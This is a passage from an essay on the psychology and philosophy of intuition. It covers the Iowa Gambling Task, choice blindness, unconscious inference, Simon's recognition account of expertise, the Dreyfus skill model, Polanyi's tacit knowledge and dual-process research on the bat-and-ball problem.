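The result depends on how well the questions revealed what players knew. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) gave 20 students the original open questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average winnings and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. They did this because the decks have a fixed order and the $100 decks do better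 at first, so an early preference for them can be sensible.

Players in the second group knew much more than the original study suggested. When first questioned, after 20 cards, 85% named a good deck as the one they would stick with. Nearly every time players chose well, they could also report enough about the decks to justify the choice. Their answers were better than their choices, perhaps because some were still exploring. Newell and Shanks add that in the 1997 study, the preference for good decks before players had a hunch was not statistically significant.

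Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, accept that the new study undermines the traditional test for unconscious knowledge, which is to ask people what they know. But they say their theory is mainly about emotion, and that the signals may be conscious. Some of their patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Unlike healthy players, these patients did not sweat in anticipation. This is a reasonable defence of the theory about emotion, but it gives up the claim that the signals are unconscious, which would have supported the hidden-computation view.

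It is also doubtful that the sweating comes before the better choices. In a study by Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues, players favoured the good decks by about card 40 but sweated more before the bad ones only from about card 80. In another study, the difference in sweating appeared slightly before the difference in choices, but the players also showed awareness at least as early as they showed a preference.

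So the task provides little evidence that people learn which decks are good without knowing it. It leaves open how they know. Maia and McClelland suggest that players may produce their estimates only when asked, by sampling remembered cards. A player could then report that deck C wins about $25 a card without any access to the sampling. Her estimate would be conscious but the calculation behind it hidden, which is how the hidden-computation view describes intuition in general. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

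### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly switched the pictures, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway. The British Psychological Society reports that these explanations did not differ from ordinary ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it.

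Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom later found the same effect with abstract patterns as well as faces. People seldom noticed the switch, and in a memory test they often remembered the switched picture as their own choice. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

The method has a clear advantage over the stockings study, where critics could argue that "quality" was a true explanation. If a man says he chose a woman's picture because of her earrings, but the woman he chose wore none, he must have made up the reason afterwards, presumably by looking at the picture in front of him.

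It is less clear what this shows about choices when nobody switches the pictures. A person may know her reasons while choosing and forget them seconds later, in which case the experiment shows a failure of memory. The distinction between introspection and retrospection in *Telling Just What We Know* also matters here. The similarity between the two sets of explanations suggests that people may often invent reasons for their real choices too, but invented and remembered reasons could also sound alike. The experiment does establish that people can't reliably judge whether their own explanation is true by how convincing it seems.

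### What counts as a good test of awareness

Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a test of awareness. It must be reliable, so that embarrassment, for example, doesn't distort the answers. Its questions must be about the information people actually used, and people must answer them during the task or immediately afterwards. It must also be sensitive, giving people good cues to recall what they know. The questions in the stockings study and the grammar experiments were arguably about the wrong information, and the open questions in the Iowa task were not sensitive enough. After reviewing several other lines of research, Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions.

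Other psychologists and philosophers replied in the same journal. In *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?*, Huizenga and colleagues (2014) went further and argued that there is no convincing evidence that unconscious processes are better than conscious ones. In *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) welcomed the advice about methods but thought the scepticism unwarranted. They pointed out that an accurate report doesn't prove that the reported knowledge caused the decision. A player in the Iowa task might rate a deck highly because it gives her a good feeling, and only then form an opinion about its winnings. In their reply to the commentaries, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell concede that this is hard to rule out, but they think the evidence on timing counts against it.

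Max Velmans argued that readers must analyse grammar unconsciously, because they stress "refuse" differently each time it appears in a sentence about dustmen who "will refuse to take the refuse". Shanks and Newell answer that people hesitate at the second "refuse" and are aware of correcting themselves. They also hold that only a whole person can be conscious or unconscious of something, so it makes no sense to ask whether a brain area's computation, such as its analysis of the text, is conscious.

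This answer greatly reduces the conflict with the hidden-computation view. Shanks and Newell accept that brains carry out computations that people cannot report, but they decline to call them unconscious decisions. They reject the idea of a clever unconscious that weighs evidence much as a person would. One commentary quoted Jonathan Haidt's description of moral intuitions that appear without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Shanks and Newell asked how anyone knew that evidence had been weighed at all, since perhaps the person had relied on a single reason.

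They also expect people to know more about their skills than they first say. In one study they cite, people had surprisingly rich and accurate knowledge of the cues they use when deciding whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball. Similarly, the nurses gradually identified signs of infection in newborns. An intuition may therefore arise without conscious reasoning even though the person could report much of its basis if asked the right questions.

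### Helmholtz's unconscious inference

If some of the steps behind a judgement are inaccessible to consciousness, they might be a kind of reasoning or merely a cause of belief. The 19th-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the processes behind perception to reasoning. *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, by Ludwig and Munroe, quotes an 1867 passage in which he says that we have direct access only to events at our nerves and arrive from these effects at an idea of their cause. He says the outcome is like that of an inference, but the process is generally unconscious.

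Size perception is a good example. A man 20 metres away spans about half the visual angle he does at 10 metres, but he doesn't look half as tall. According to Emmert's law, perceived size is proportional to perceived distance multiplied by visual angle. Doubling the distance and halving the angle leaves the product unchanged, so he looks the same height. On Helmholtz's theory, the visual system infers his size from the distance and the angle. This would also explain the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars lie across a drawing of a railway track that narrows towards the top. The upper bar looks further away, so it looks longer.

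Helmholtz doubted whether the word "conclusion" applied here in its ordinary sense. Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that it does. He follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who treats inference as changing one's view to make it more coherent and explain more, with as few changes as possible. This can happen without awareness, and Kiefer thinks that some computer models of perception do it.

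If intuition is inference in this literal sense, it can be rational or go wrong in the same ways as conscious reasoning. On Goldman's theory, an intuition would be justified only if its hidden premises were justified and the process were conditionally reliable. A manager's sense that an applicant is dishonest would not be justified if it came from an unconscious prejudice, even if the inference were perfect.

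Kiefer's definition counts only rational changes as inference, which seems to make bad reasoning impossible. He suggests that apparent errors may be correct reasoning about the wrong problem. In the medical problem, where one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who ignored that figure and assumed a one-in-two chance of disease would calculate 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%. Many of the Harvard group gave this answer, though they may just have subtracted the 5% error rate from 100%. But a doctor who replaces one in 1,000 with one in two has still made a serious mistake, and it seems odd to call her judgement rational because the rest of her calculation was sound.

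### Subdoxastic states

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich gives the name "subdoxastic" (roughly, "below belief") to hidden states that help to produce beliefs. Unlike beliefs, these states are inaccessible to consciousness and largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning.

In his example, a speaker's mind stores a certain grammatical rule and uses it to understand sentences. She also believes that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If she believed the rule, she could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But the stored rule is available only for understanding language, so she draws no such conclusion. By contrast, almost any belief can combine with others. A belief that the shops are shut could affect her plans for dinner, her opinion of a neighbour who claims to have been shopping, or her guess about the date.

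The process behind a judgement can also lack access to conscious beliefs. As with the Müller-Lyer lines, measuring the bars in the Ponzo illusion doesn't make them look equal, because the belief that they are equal doesn't reach the process that estimates size.

Intuitions that come from subdoxastic states could still be reliable. Since these states are not beliefs, Goldman's demand for justified input beliefs wouldn't apply to them, and the intuitions would be justified in roughly the way perceptions are. However, they would be less responsive to evidence. A person who learned that such an intuition was wrong could refuse to believe it but couldn't correct its source by argument. She might need new experience to retrain the source, and some sources might not change at all.

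### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian's account of inference gives a reason to deny that the hidden steps are reasoning. His "taking condition" says that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. If rain reminds someone of her grandmother because they once got soaked together, she has not inferred anything. A gambler who expects red because he takes a run of black to support that prediction has made an inference, though a bad one. The condition also captures the idea that inferring is something people do rather than something that happens to them.

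Boghossian identifies the taking in this condition with following a rule of inference, so the thinker doesn't need a further belief about whether the step is valid. This lets him avoid restarting the regress in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, where Achilles had to add a new premise at every step.

Ludwig and Munroe use this condition, among others, against theories that the visual system makes inferences the person could not access even in principle. They argue that the person who sees the man can't be the one inferring his height, since small children perceive size without any concept of a visual angle. The inference would have to be made by a homunculus, a little agent inside her that takes the angle and the distance to support a conclusion about size. Such an agent would need beliefs, goals and a grasp of geometry that it could use elsewhere, but Ludwig and Munroe see no more reason to attribute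 goals to part of the visual system than to the heart.

They also argue that explaining a person's ability to judge size by an inner agent's ability to reason leaves the agent's ability unexplained. Explaining that ability by further agents inside the first leads to a regress. If we can instead explain the agent without mentioning inference, we could have explained the person in the same way, and the agent was unnecessary.

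Daniel Dennett suggested that the regress is harmless if the agents become simpler at each level, until a plain mechanism can perform the task. Ludwig and Munroe reply that even a stupid agent needs beliefs and concepts to make an inference. This seems right if "inference" has its ordinary meaning. Kiefer, however, rejects the picture of separate inner agents and holds that the person herself makes the inference, unconsciously. The dispute is therefore largely about whether inference requires more than a suitable change of view, which experiments on awareness can't settle.

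Ludwig and Munroe are content for scientists to keep describing perception as if it were inference. A process can have the structure of reasoning without its content, and they call such a process "ratiomorphic" (shaped like reason), a word they take from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. If the process for judging size has the structure of Emmert's law, we can predict that misleading distance cues will produce mistakes about size, as in the Ponzo illusion. That shared structure is enough for the hidden-computation view, on which intuition is a computation that doesn't require anyone inside the head to be reasoning.

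On this account, it would be a mistake to call the hidden process rational or irrational, just as it would be for digestion. The person's judgement can be called either, because she can check it against her other beliefs, look at how often such judgements have been right, and decide whether to accept it. If she reasons from her good record that this feeling is probably right too, she takes her premises to support her conclusion, even though she had no part in producing the feeling.

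The nurses fall somewhere between these cases. Once they could name their cues, they could also teach and reconsider them, so their knowledge of them was not subdoxastic in Stich's sense, or did not remain so. The grammatical rule in his example is different, since a speaker could learn it from a linguist but probably couldn't find it by recalling particular conversations. Researchers have to establish for each skill how much of an expert's intuition is like the nurses' cues and how much is like the rule.

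## Expert intuition: recognition or something outside reason

The nurses recognised infections before they could name the signs, much as people recognise a friend without being able to list the features of her face. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that expert intuition was exactly this. Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, imagines a woman in Singapore who is telling her friends about a new recipe. One of them asks how long the dish should stay in the oven. The woman answers, then says that she has no systematic rules for such things and just uses her intuition, which is all a matter of experience. Simon thinks she has summed up what psychologists know about expertise. On his account, her answer comes about in four steps:

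1. Something in the situation acts as a cue. Here it is the question about this particular dish.
2. The cue matches a pattern that she has stored in memory from earlier meals.
3. The match gives her access to information stored with the pattern, such as a cooking time.
4. She becomes aware of the cooking time but not of the matching.

Simon concludes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

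Simon wrote computer programs that work this way, using instructions he calls productions, which have the form "if this condition holds, then do that". For example, one production might lead a doctor from certain symptoms to a diagnosis of measles, and another from that diagnosis to the usual treatment. The condition can include a goal, so a cook who sees eggs might think of an omelette if she is making dinner, but not if she is looking for the milk. Simon compares a large set of productions to an encyclopedia whose index entries are the cues.

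Simon's description of a computer program matches the first equation of the deterministic machine. On his account, the cook's stored patterns are part of her hidden state.

Simon saw no conflict between intuition and analysis. A chess master in a tournament spends a lot of time working out possible continuations. When he plays many weaker opponents at once, he moves quickly and relies almost wholly on recognising the weaknesses they create, but according to Simon he plays only a little worse. So most of his skill lies in recognition, and analysis adds something when he has time.

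### What chess masters remember

An expert often judges a situation she has never seen, so recognition can't always mean matching it to a single memory. Research on chess suggests what she might match instead. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered no more moves than weaker players and looked no further ahead, but spent their time on better moves. The masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

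In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares on the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. With nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, they got 81%, 49% and 33% of the pieces right. But when the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

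Chase and Simon's explanation is that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks, and didn't simply have a better memory. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, they can remember 20 or more pieces. Chunks also explain how a master can recognise something in a new position. The master happened to know four of the nine puzzle positions, but knowing the whole position added little to knowing its parts, since he remembered these four hardly any better than the other five (83% against 79%).

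Three players is a small sample, and later work has corrected some details. *Skilled chessplayers and random positions*, a review of later experiments, found that strong players generally keep a small advantage even with random boards. This is compatible with the theory, since a random board may contain a few familiar groups by chance. Chase and Simon had also proposed that a pause of two seconds or more between pieces marks the end of a chunk. *Expert Chess Memory* confirmed this boundary, although its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

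The more serious limitation is that these experiments measured memory for positions, and a person could remember a position well and still choose a bad move. Chase and Simon infer that the patterns a master remembers also bring good moves to mind. That would explain why de Groot's masters started with better candidate moves, but the memory test doesn't establish that this happens.

### Fire commanders

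In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders about their decisions in 32 difficult incidents. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average. The interviewers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. The commanders made about 78% of these decisions in under a minute. In 127 of the 156 cases, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what was typical for it, without considering an alternative. They generally didn't feel that they had made a decision.

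A firefighter once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and his colleagues suggest he had noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water didn't fit together as they had in fires he knew.

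One incident, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, fell outside the commanders' experience. They deliberated much more during it, nearly always in groups. Simon's account predicts this, because people cannot recognise what they have never learned.

The method has weaknesses, most of which Klein and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier. The interviewers often had to infer the alternatives or suggest them to the commander, and nobody formally checked whether different researchers would classify the same decision in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson's work also gives reason to distrust what people say about the causes of their choices. But "I didn't compare any options" describes what was in a commander's mind, and people are probably better at reporting their thoughts than at identifying causes. The study doesn't show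 that the decisions were right. Whether they were would depend on whether fires offer good cues and commanders get good feedback.

Klein and his colleagues also looked for decisions that followed a simple rule, and found none that a complete novice could have applied safely. For example, "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is no use to someone who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. Simon would put the commander's ability to tell into the "if" part of a production, but his best-known critics doubted that this could be done.

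### Five stages of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, agreed with Simon that experts see what to do because of long experience, but denied that they do so by applying rules. In the brothers' model of how adults learn a skill, people rely on rules in the early stages. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the model with driving and chess.

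| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 | Exchanges pieces whenever the points gained exceed the points lost |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Recognises a weakened king's side and knows that one should attack it |
| Competence | Leaving a motorway, considers the speed and the road surface and decides whether to brake | Chooses a plan, such as attacking the king, and ignores whatever is irrelevant to it |
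| Proficiency | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do | Sees at once that an attack is right, then calculates how to carry it out |
| Expertise | Eases off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without deciding to | Sees the best move at once |

The novice's rules work badly because they leave out context. A car will stall if the driver changes up too soon on a hill, and a chess player who always exchanges to gain points will fall for a sacrifice. At the third stage, learners have to choose a plan with no rule for deciding which is right, so they feel responsible for the result. Dreyfus thinks this emotional involvement is necessary for further progress. He cites Patricia Benner's finding that student nurses stop improving and eventually burn out unless they take pleasure in good work and feel remorse for mistakes.

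The Dreyfus brothers' book *Mind over Machine* (1986) says that "experts act arationally", by which they meant something more limited than a strong separate-faculty view. In a passage that the psychologist Fernand Gobet quotes in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, they say that "rational" has come to mean "calculative", and they define arational behaviour as "action without conscious analytic decomposition and recombination". An arational action is therefore outside reasoning but need not be contrary to it, rather like Jung's "irrational" functions. A driver who brakes correctly on almost every bend is acting arationally, yet her judgement of speed is reliable and responds to evidence. The definition rules out only conscious analysis, so an arational action could still be the output of a hidden computation.

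Stuart Dreyfus describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, had to add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he could choose good moves with little or no conscious analysis, although the account doesn't compare his play with and without the numbers. Simon could accept the result, since he also thought that fast chess relies on recognition. Dreyfus himself likens Kaplan to a politician who recognises thousands of faces.

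The two men disagreed about what produces the recognition. Dreyfus discusses a brain-imaging study that found different patterns of activity in amateurs and grandmasters during play. The researchers concluded that the grandmasters were retrieving chunks from memory. Dreyfus objects that the images show a difference between the two groups but not what either brain is doing. He is right, but the images can't support his own view that experts use no rules, for the same reason.

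### Do experts search?

In 2018, Gobet wrote that, according to the Dreyfuses, experts neither search through possibilities nor think analytically, and that the evidence from chess refutes this. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called his description a straw man. The brothers had said only that experts don't solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally". Their book also describes what experts do when they are unsure. A chess master may then put "calculation in the service of intuition" by working through a series of moves and judging the resulting position intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus argued in 1982 that such calculation is not crucial even in chess, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

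In his reply, Gobet cites de Groot's records of players thinking aloud as they chose a move. All the records from the standard version of the experiment contain search. Two of the three positions he discusses were perhaps unusual, but the third was normal, and several players remarked that it resembled positions or openings they knew. Gobet also accuses the brothers of contradicting themselves about abnormal situations. They write in one place that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and in another that experts calculate, but they don't explain when each applies.

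Gobet seems to have the stronger case about slow chess. His evidence is less relevant to fast chess or driving, and a person who has to think aloud may analyse more than she otherwise would. A defender of the Dreyfuses could also say that a situation stops being normal as soon as an expert needs to think about it, but that would make it true by definition that experts don't deliberate in normal situations, and no record of a chess player could count against the claim.

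Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, still defend the five-stage model and apply it to people who supervise the work of AI systems. In their description of Gobet's theory, stored patterns allow rapid recognition and guide a selective search. This is fairly close to the idea that calculation serves intuition. Both sides accept that experts recognise a great deal immediately and sometimes calculate, so the dispute about search doesn't settle whether recognition is itself a computation.

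### Must a computer follow rules that people can state?

The Dreyfus case against computation is usually understood as follows:

1. Computing means following rules that someone could state.
2. Experts follow no such rules.
3. So expertise is not computing.

The brothers support the second premise by describing what skilled action is like. Pilots report that they stop feeling that they are flying an aeroplane and simply feel that they are flying. They also report that they fly worse if they suddenly reflect on what they are doing. There also seem to be more kinds of situation than anyone could list, so adding exceptions to the novice's rules would never produce an expert.

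None of this excludes rules that work unconsciously. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, the original report on the model, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) admit that they have no argument in principle against the idea that the brain stores abstract rules. But they say there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Seymour Papert had made a related complaint about Hubert Dreyfus's earlier writings, that Dreyfus treats his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to think that no algorithm can.

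The first premise has a different problem, because "rule" can mean either any exact instruction or a rule about the subject, such as "attack a weakened king's side". An engineer who trained a neural network to choose chess moves could print every exact instruction it follows, but none of them would mention a king or an attack.

If "rule" means any exact instruction, the first premise is true. But the second premise is then that nothing in an expert's brain works by exact instructions. Her inability to state any is no evidence for that, since she can't observe her neurons. If "rule" means a rule about chess or driving, the second premise is quite plausible, but the first is false, because the network computes without such rules. The argument seems convincing only if the meaning of "rule" changes between the premises.

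In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguish two approaches to artificial intelligence that began in the 1950s. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell held that anything with general intelligence works by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Frank Rosenblatt instead built a simple neural network, the perceptron, which learned to sort patterns. The brothers argue that researchers gave up on networks too early, partly because of a philosophical prejudice in favour of breaking everything down into simple elements. They also observe that the units in the middle of a network need not correspond to any feature a person could recognise and use.

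So their real target was Simon's kind of program, and the argument is much stronger against it. If the cook can't say what she responds to, a programmer will struggle to write the "if" part of her productions. But a network can learn to respond to the right cases without anyone writing the condition down. Simon could therefore be right that intuition is recognition even if he was wrong about productions, and the hidden-computation view depends only on the claim about recognition.

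At the end of *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the brothers say that human intelligence depends on an organism's purposes and on goals it picks up from its culture, and that networks "still have a very long way to go". This objection is about purposes rather than rules, and it applies more to general intelligence than to a single skill. A network learns by correcting its errors whether or not it cares about them, and some networks now play chess better than any person. Benner's nurses may well need remorse to improve, but that doesn't mean every system that learns a skill needs it.

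### Polanyi, Simon and the *Meno*

The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a more general claim about what people can't state. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), he started from face recognition, which shows that "we can know more than we can tell". A witness can help the police put together a likeness from drawings of noses and mouths, but she has to match each drawing with the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

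Polanyi thought that scientific discovery also depends on tacit knowledge, and argued for this using a paradox from Plato's *Meno*. If you already know the answer to a question, you don't need to look for it, and if you don't know it, you wouldn't recognise it when you found it, so inquiry seems pointless. Polanyi replied that a scientist who sees a good problem already has a tacit sense of what would solve it, and that this sense guides her search.

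Bradie, in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that one can easily escape the paradox without appealing to tacit knowledge. Simon joined in with a short note in the journal of the Philosophy of Science Association (1976), arguing that a searcher needs only a generator to produce proposed solutions and a test that any solution must pass.

His example was Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone looking for a counterexample can generate the even numbers in order and test each one by trying all the pairs of primes below it. She rejects 28 because it is 5 + 23. She would recognise a counterexample if she found one, because she already knows exactly what it would be like.

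This answers the paradox wherever there is a test, but Polanyi was also asking how scientists know where to look. Trying every possibility in order is hopeless for most problems. Simon answered that rules of thumb guide the search and that people can, in principle, state them. Chuma and colleagues point out that in many of the best recent programs, an exact test checks the results, as Simon proposed, but networks guide the search without producing reasons. That counts against Simon's claim that the guidance can be stated, but not against the hidden-computation view, because the guidance is still computed.

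### A preference that disappears under repair

Chuma and colleagues think there is a deeper reason why some tacit knowledge can't be stated. Polanyi observed that a pianist may falter if he shifts his attention from the music to his fingers. Their paper describes a computer memory in which something similar happens. Two of its four authors work for Shuhari System, which sells hardware based on this memory, though the argument doesn't depend on how well the hardware performs.

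The memory holds records of who taught whom, and a program uses it to trace the teachers of 64 winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, back through the centuries. Each record is spread over many blocks, and each lookup takes a vote among them. Sometimes two records need the same place in a block, and that block casts no vote. The share of blocks that agree, typically about 0.997, is the memory's confidence in that step. The program multiplies these shares along a line of teachers, so a line of 10 steps scores about 0.970 and one of 20 steps about 0.942. It therefore favours direct lines over roundabout ones, although nobody instructed it to.

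The memory can also repair every clash between records, which makes each step exact and easy to check. The confidence is then 1 at every step, so the product is 1 for every line. This removes the preference, and the program falls back on alphabetical order, which moves Leibniz from second in the original ranking to twentieth. The preference returns if the operators turn the repairs off. Chuma and colleagues conclude that Simon recognised only the kind of tacit knowledge that the right question would bring out, and overlooked a kind that vanishes when one makes it explicit.

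The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The preference may be little more than "choose the shorter line", which is easy to state. Chuma and colleagues concede that they have not yet measured where the two rankings differ. The repairs reveal how the program works, but they also change the numbers it works with. An engineer who left the clashes alone could still record every vote and work out afterwards why one line beat another. Similarly, a pianist who plays badly while thinking about his fingers might learn a great deal from a film of them.

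## One kind of thinking or two

A chess master who sees at once that an attack is right, and then calculates how to carry it out, seems to think in two different ways. Dual-process theories hold that there are two kinds of process, while their critics hold that there is one kind, which can run quickly or slowly. Both sides can accept that the fast thinking is a computation, so their dispute bears mainly on whether intuition is the opposite of explicit reasoning.

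### What the theory claims

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, set out a careful version of the theory. Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, but both psychologists now avoid them because they suggest that exactly two systems in the brain do the work. They think that fast responses come from many different systems. They therefore write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and define them by only a few features:

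- A Type 1 process is autonomous. It runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it.
- A Type 2 process needs working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs. A woman who works out what she would do if she missed her train has to imagine missing it without coming to believe that she has.

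The other features usually listed for each type are only typical correlates. Type 2 thinking, or deliberation, tends to be slow, but a person can also do it quickly and casually. Evans and Stanovich leave consciousness out of their definitions because they think both types can have conscious and unconscious aspects. So a Type 1 response is not quite the same as an intuition.

Evans and Stanovich also warn against the idea that Type 1 processes cause all bad thinking and Type 2 processes always lead to correct answers, which they call perhaps the most persistent fallacy about dual-process theories. Like Kahneman and Klein, they expect fast responses to do well where a person has had practice with useful cues. But other people can exploit those cues, as when a supermarket manager arranges the shelves to make customers spend more. Deliberation can produce biases too. They add that a process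 such as face recognition can be efficient or inefficient, but not rational or irrational. Their theory therefore does not support the idea that intuition is opposed to rationality, although some earlier theorists encouraged it. Seymour Epstein, for example, called his two systems "experiential" and "rational".

Theorists also disagree about how the two types interact. Evans and Stanovich are "default-interventionists", who hold that a Type 1 process quickly produces an answer, which deliberation may or may not then change. Steven Sloman proposed instead that both types work on a problem in parallel. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before the person could settle any conflict between them.

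### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

*Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* suggests that people quickly split 110 cents into 100 and 10 and overlook the words "more than". On the default-interventionist theory, this happens autonomously, and anyone who feels sure of the result stops there. Someone who deliberates might suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, hold that figure in working memory while adding up the prices, find that the total is too high, and look for another figure. *Slower is not always better* found that correct answers to the problem took longer than the usual wrong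 answer, as the theory predicts.

But failure to check can't be the whole explanation. When experimenters printed a hint that the answer was not 10 cents, the share of people who solved the problem rose by about 20 percentage points, but many still got it wrong. Some people evidently cannot find the right answer even when they know their first one is wrong. "10 cents" is also probably not always an intuition, since people can often report that they subtracted $1 from $1.10.

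### Right at the first attempt

If the theory is correct, people who solve the problem should usually think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking for two answers. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and had as long as they liked to give a final one. In *Fast logic?*, they used tight deadlines and an extra memory task to prevent deliberation before the first answer. In a typical version of the memory task, described in *Adieu Bias*, participants briefly see a grid of nine squares with dots in four of them, answer the reasoning problem, and then have to pick out that pattern from four grids.

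*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) describes seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in which people who gave the correct final answer had often given it at first. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, which summarises research with several kinds of problem, reports that the "vast majority" of people who ended up with the analytical answer had started with it. People who were correct from the start were still a minority of all participants. According to *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?*, only 27.3%, 17.8% and 23.8% of people solved the bat-and-ball problem in three of the 2019 studies. If more than half of these people gave the correct answer at first, roughly 10% to 25% of all participants did.

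De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a larger test by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which hindering deliberation reduced accuracy on a wide range of classic reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys also reports that people often struggled to justify a correct first answer but could usually justify the same answer after deliberating. We would expect this on the hidden-computation view. These people had reached a correct mathematical answer by steps they could not state, then found reasons for it by deliberating.

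### Is the logical answer exclusive to deliberation?

De Neys concludes that dual-process theorists were wrong to assume "exclusivity", the idea that on problems like these only deliberation can produce the logical answer. In another of his examples, people choose one of two trays and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance (10% against 9%), but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. People who choose wrongly on such problems tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do when the same tray has both the better ratio and more red marbles. The correct answer seems to have influenced them somewhat, and experiments find the same signs of conflict when people have little chance to deliberate.

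Defenders of the theory could reply that people deliberated a little before their first answers despite the obstacles. De Neys accepts that nobody can rule this out, since the theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how heavy a memory load would make deliberation impossible. But the reply would also cast doubt on evidence for the theory, because Evans and Stanovich rely on experiments with the same kinds of obstacle. People might also have guessed correctly by luck. The British Psychological Society reports that people answered differently when bias and logic conflicted than when they agreed, which suggests that they were not simply guessing.

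Several commentaries on De Neys's article defend exclusivity in some form or question the method. Aliya Dewey calls a version about how people select a response theoretically coherent. On such a version, both answers could come to mind intuitively, but a person might need to deliberate to choose the logical one. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, argue that research on how people work out what others are thinking provides abundant evidence of exclusivity. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys about exclusivity but objects that tasks in which one process interferes with another reveal little about how either works alone.

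Evans and Stanovich also have a simpler reply. They count rules that a person has practised until they are automatic as Type 1 processes, so their definitions allow for someone who has done a lot of algebra to see "5 cents" at once. In the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, for example, the writer solves two similar puzzles immediately, thanks to trained intuitions about ratios and exponential growth, but has to stare at the bat-and-ball problem for about a minute while the wrong answer gets in the way.

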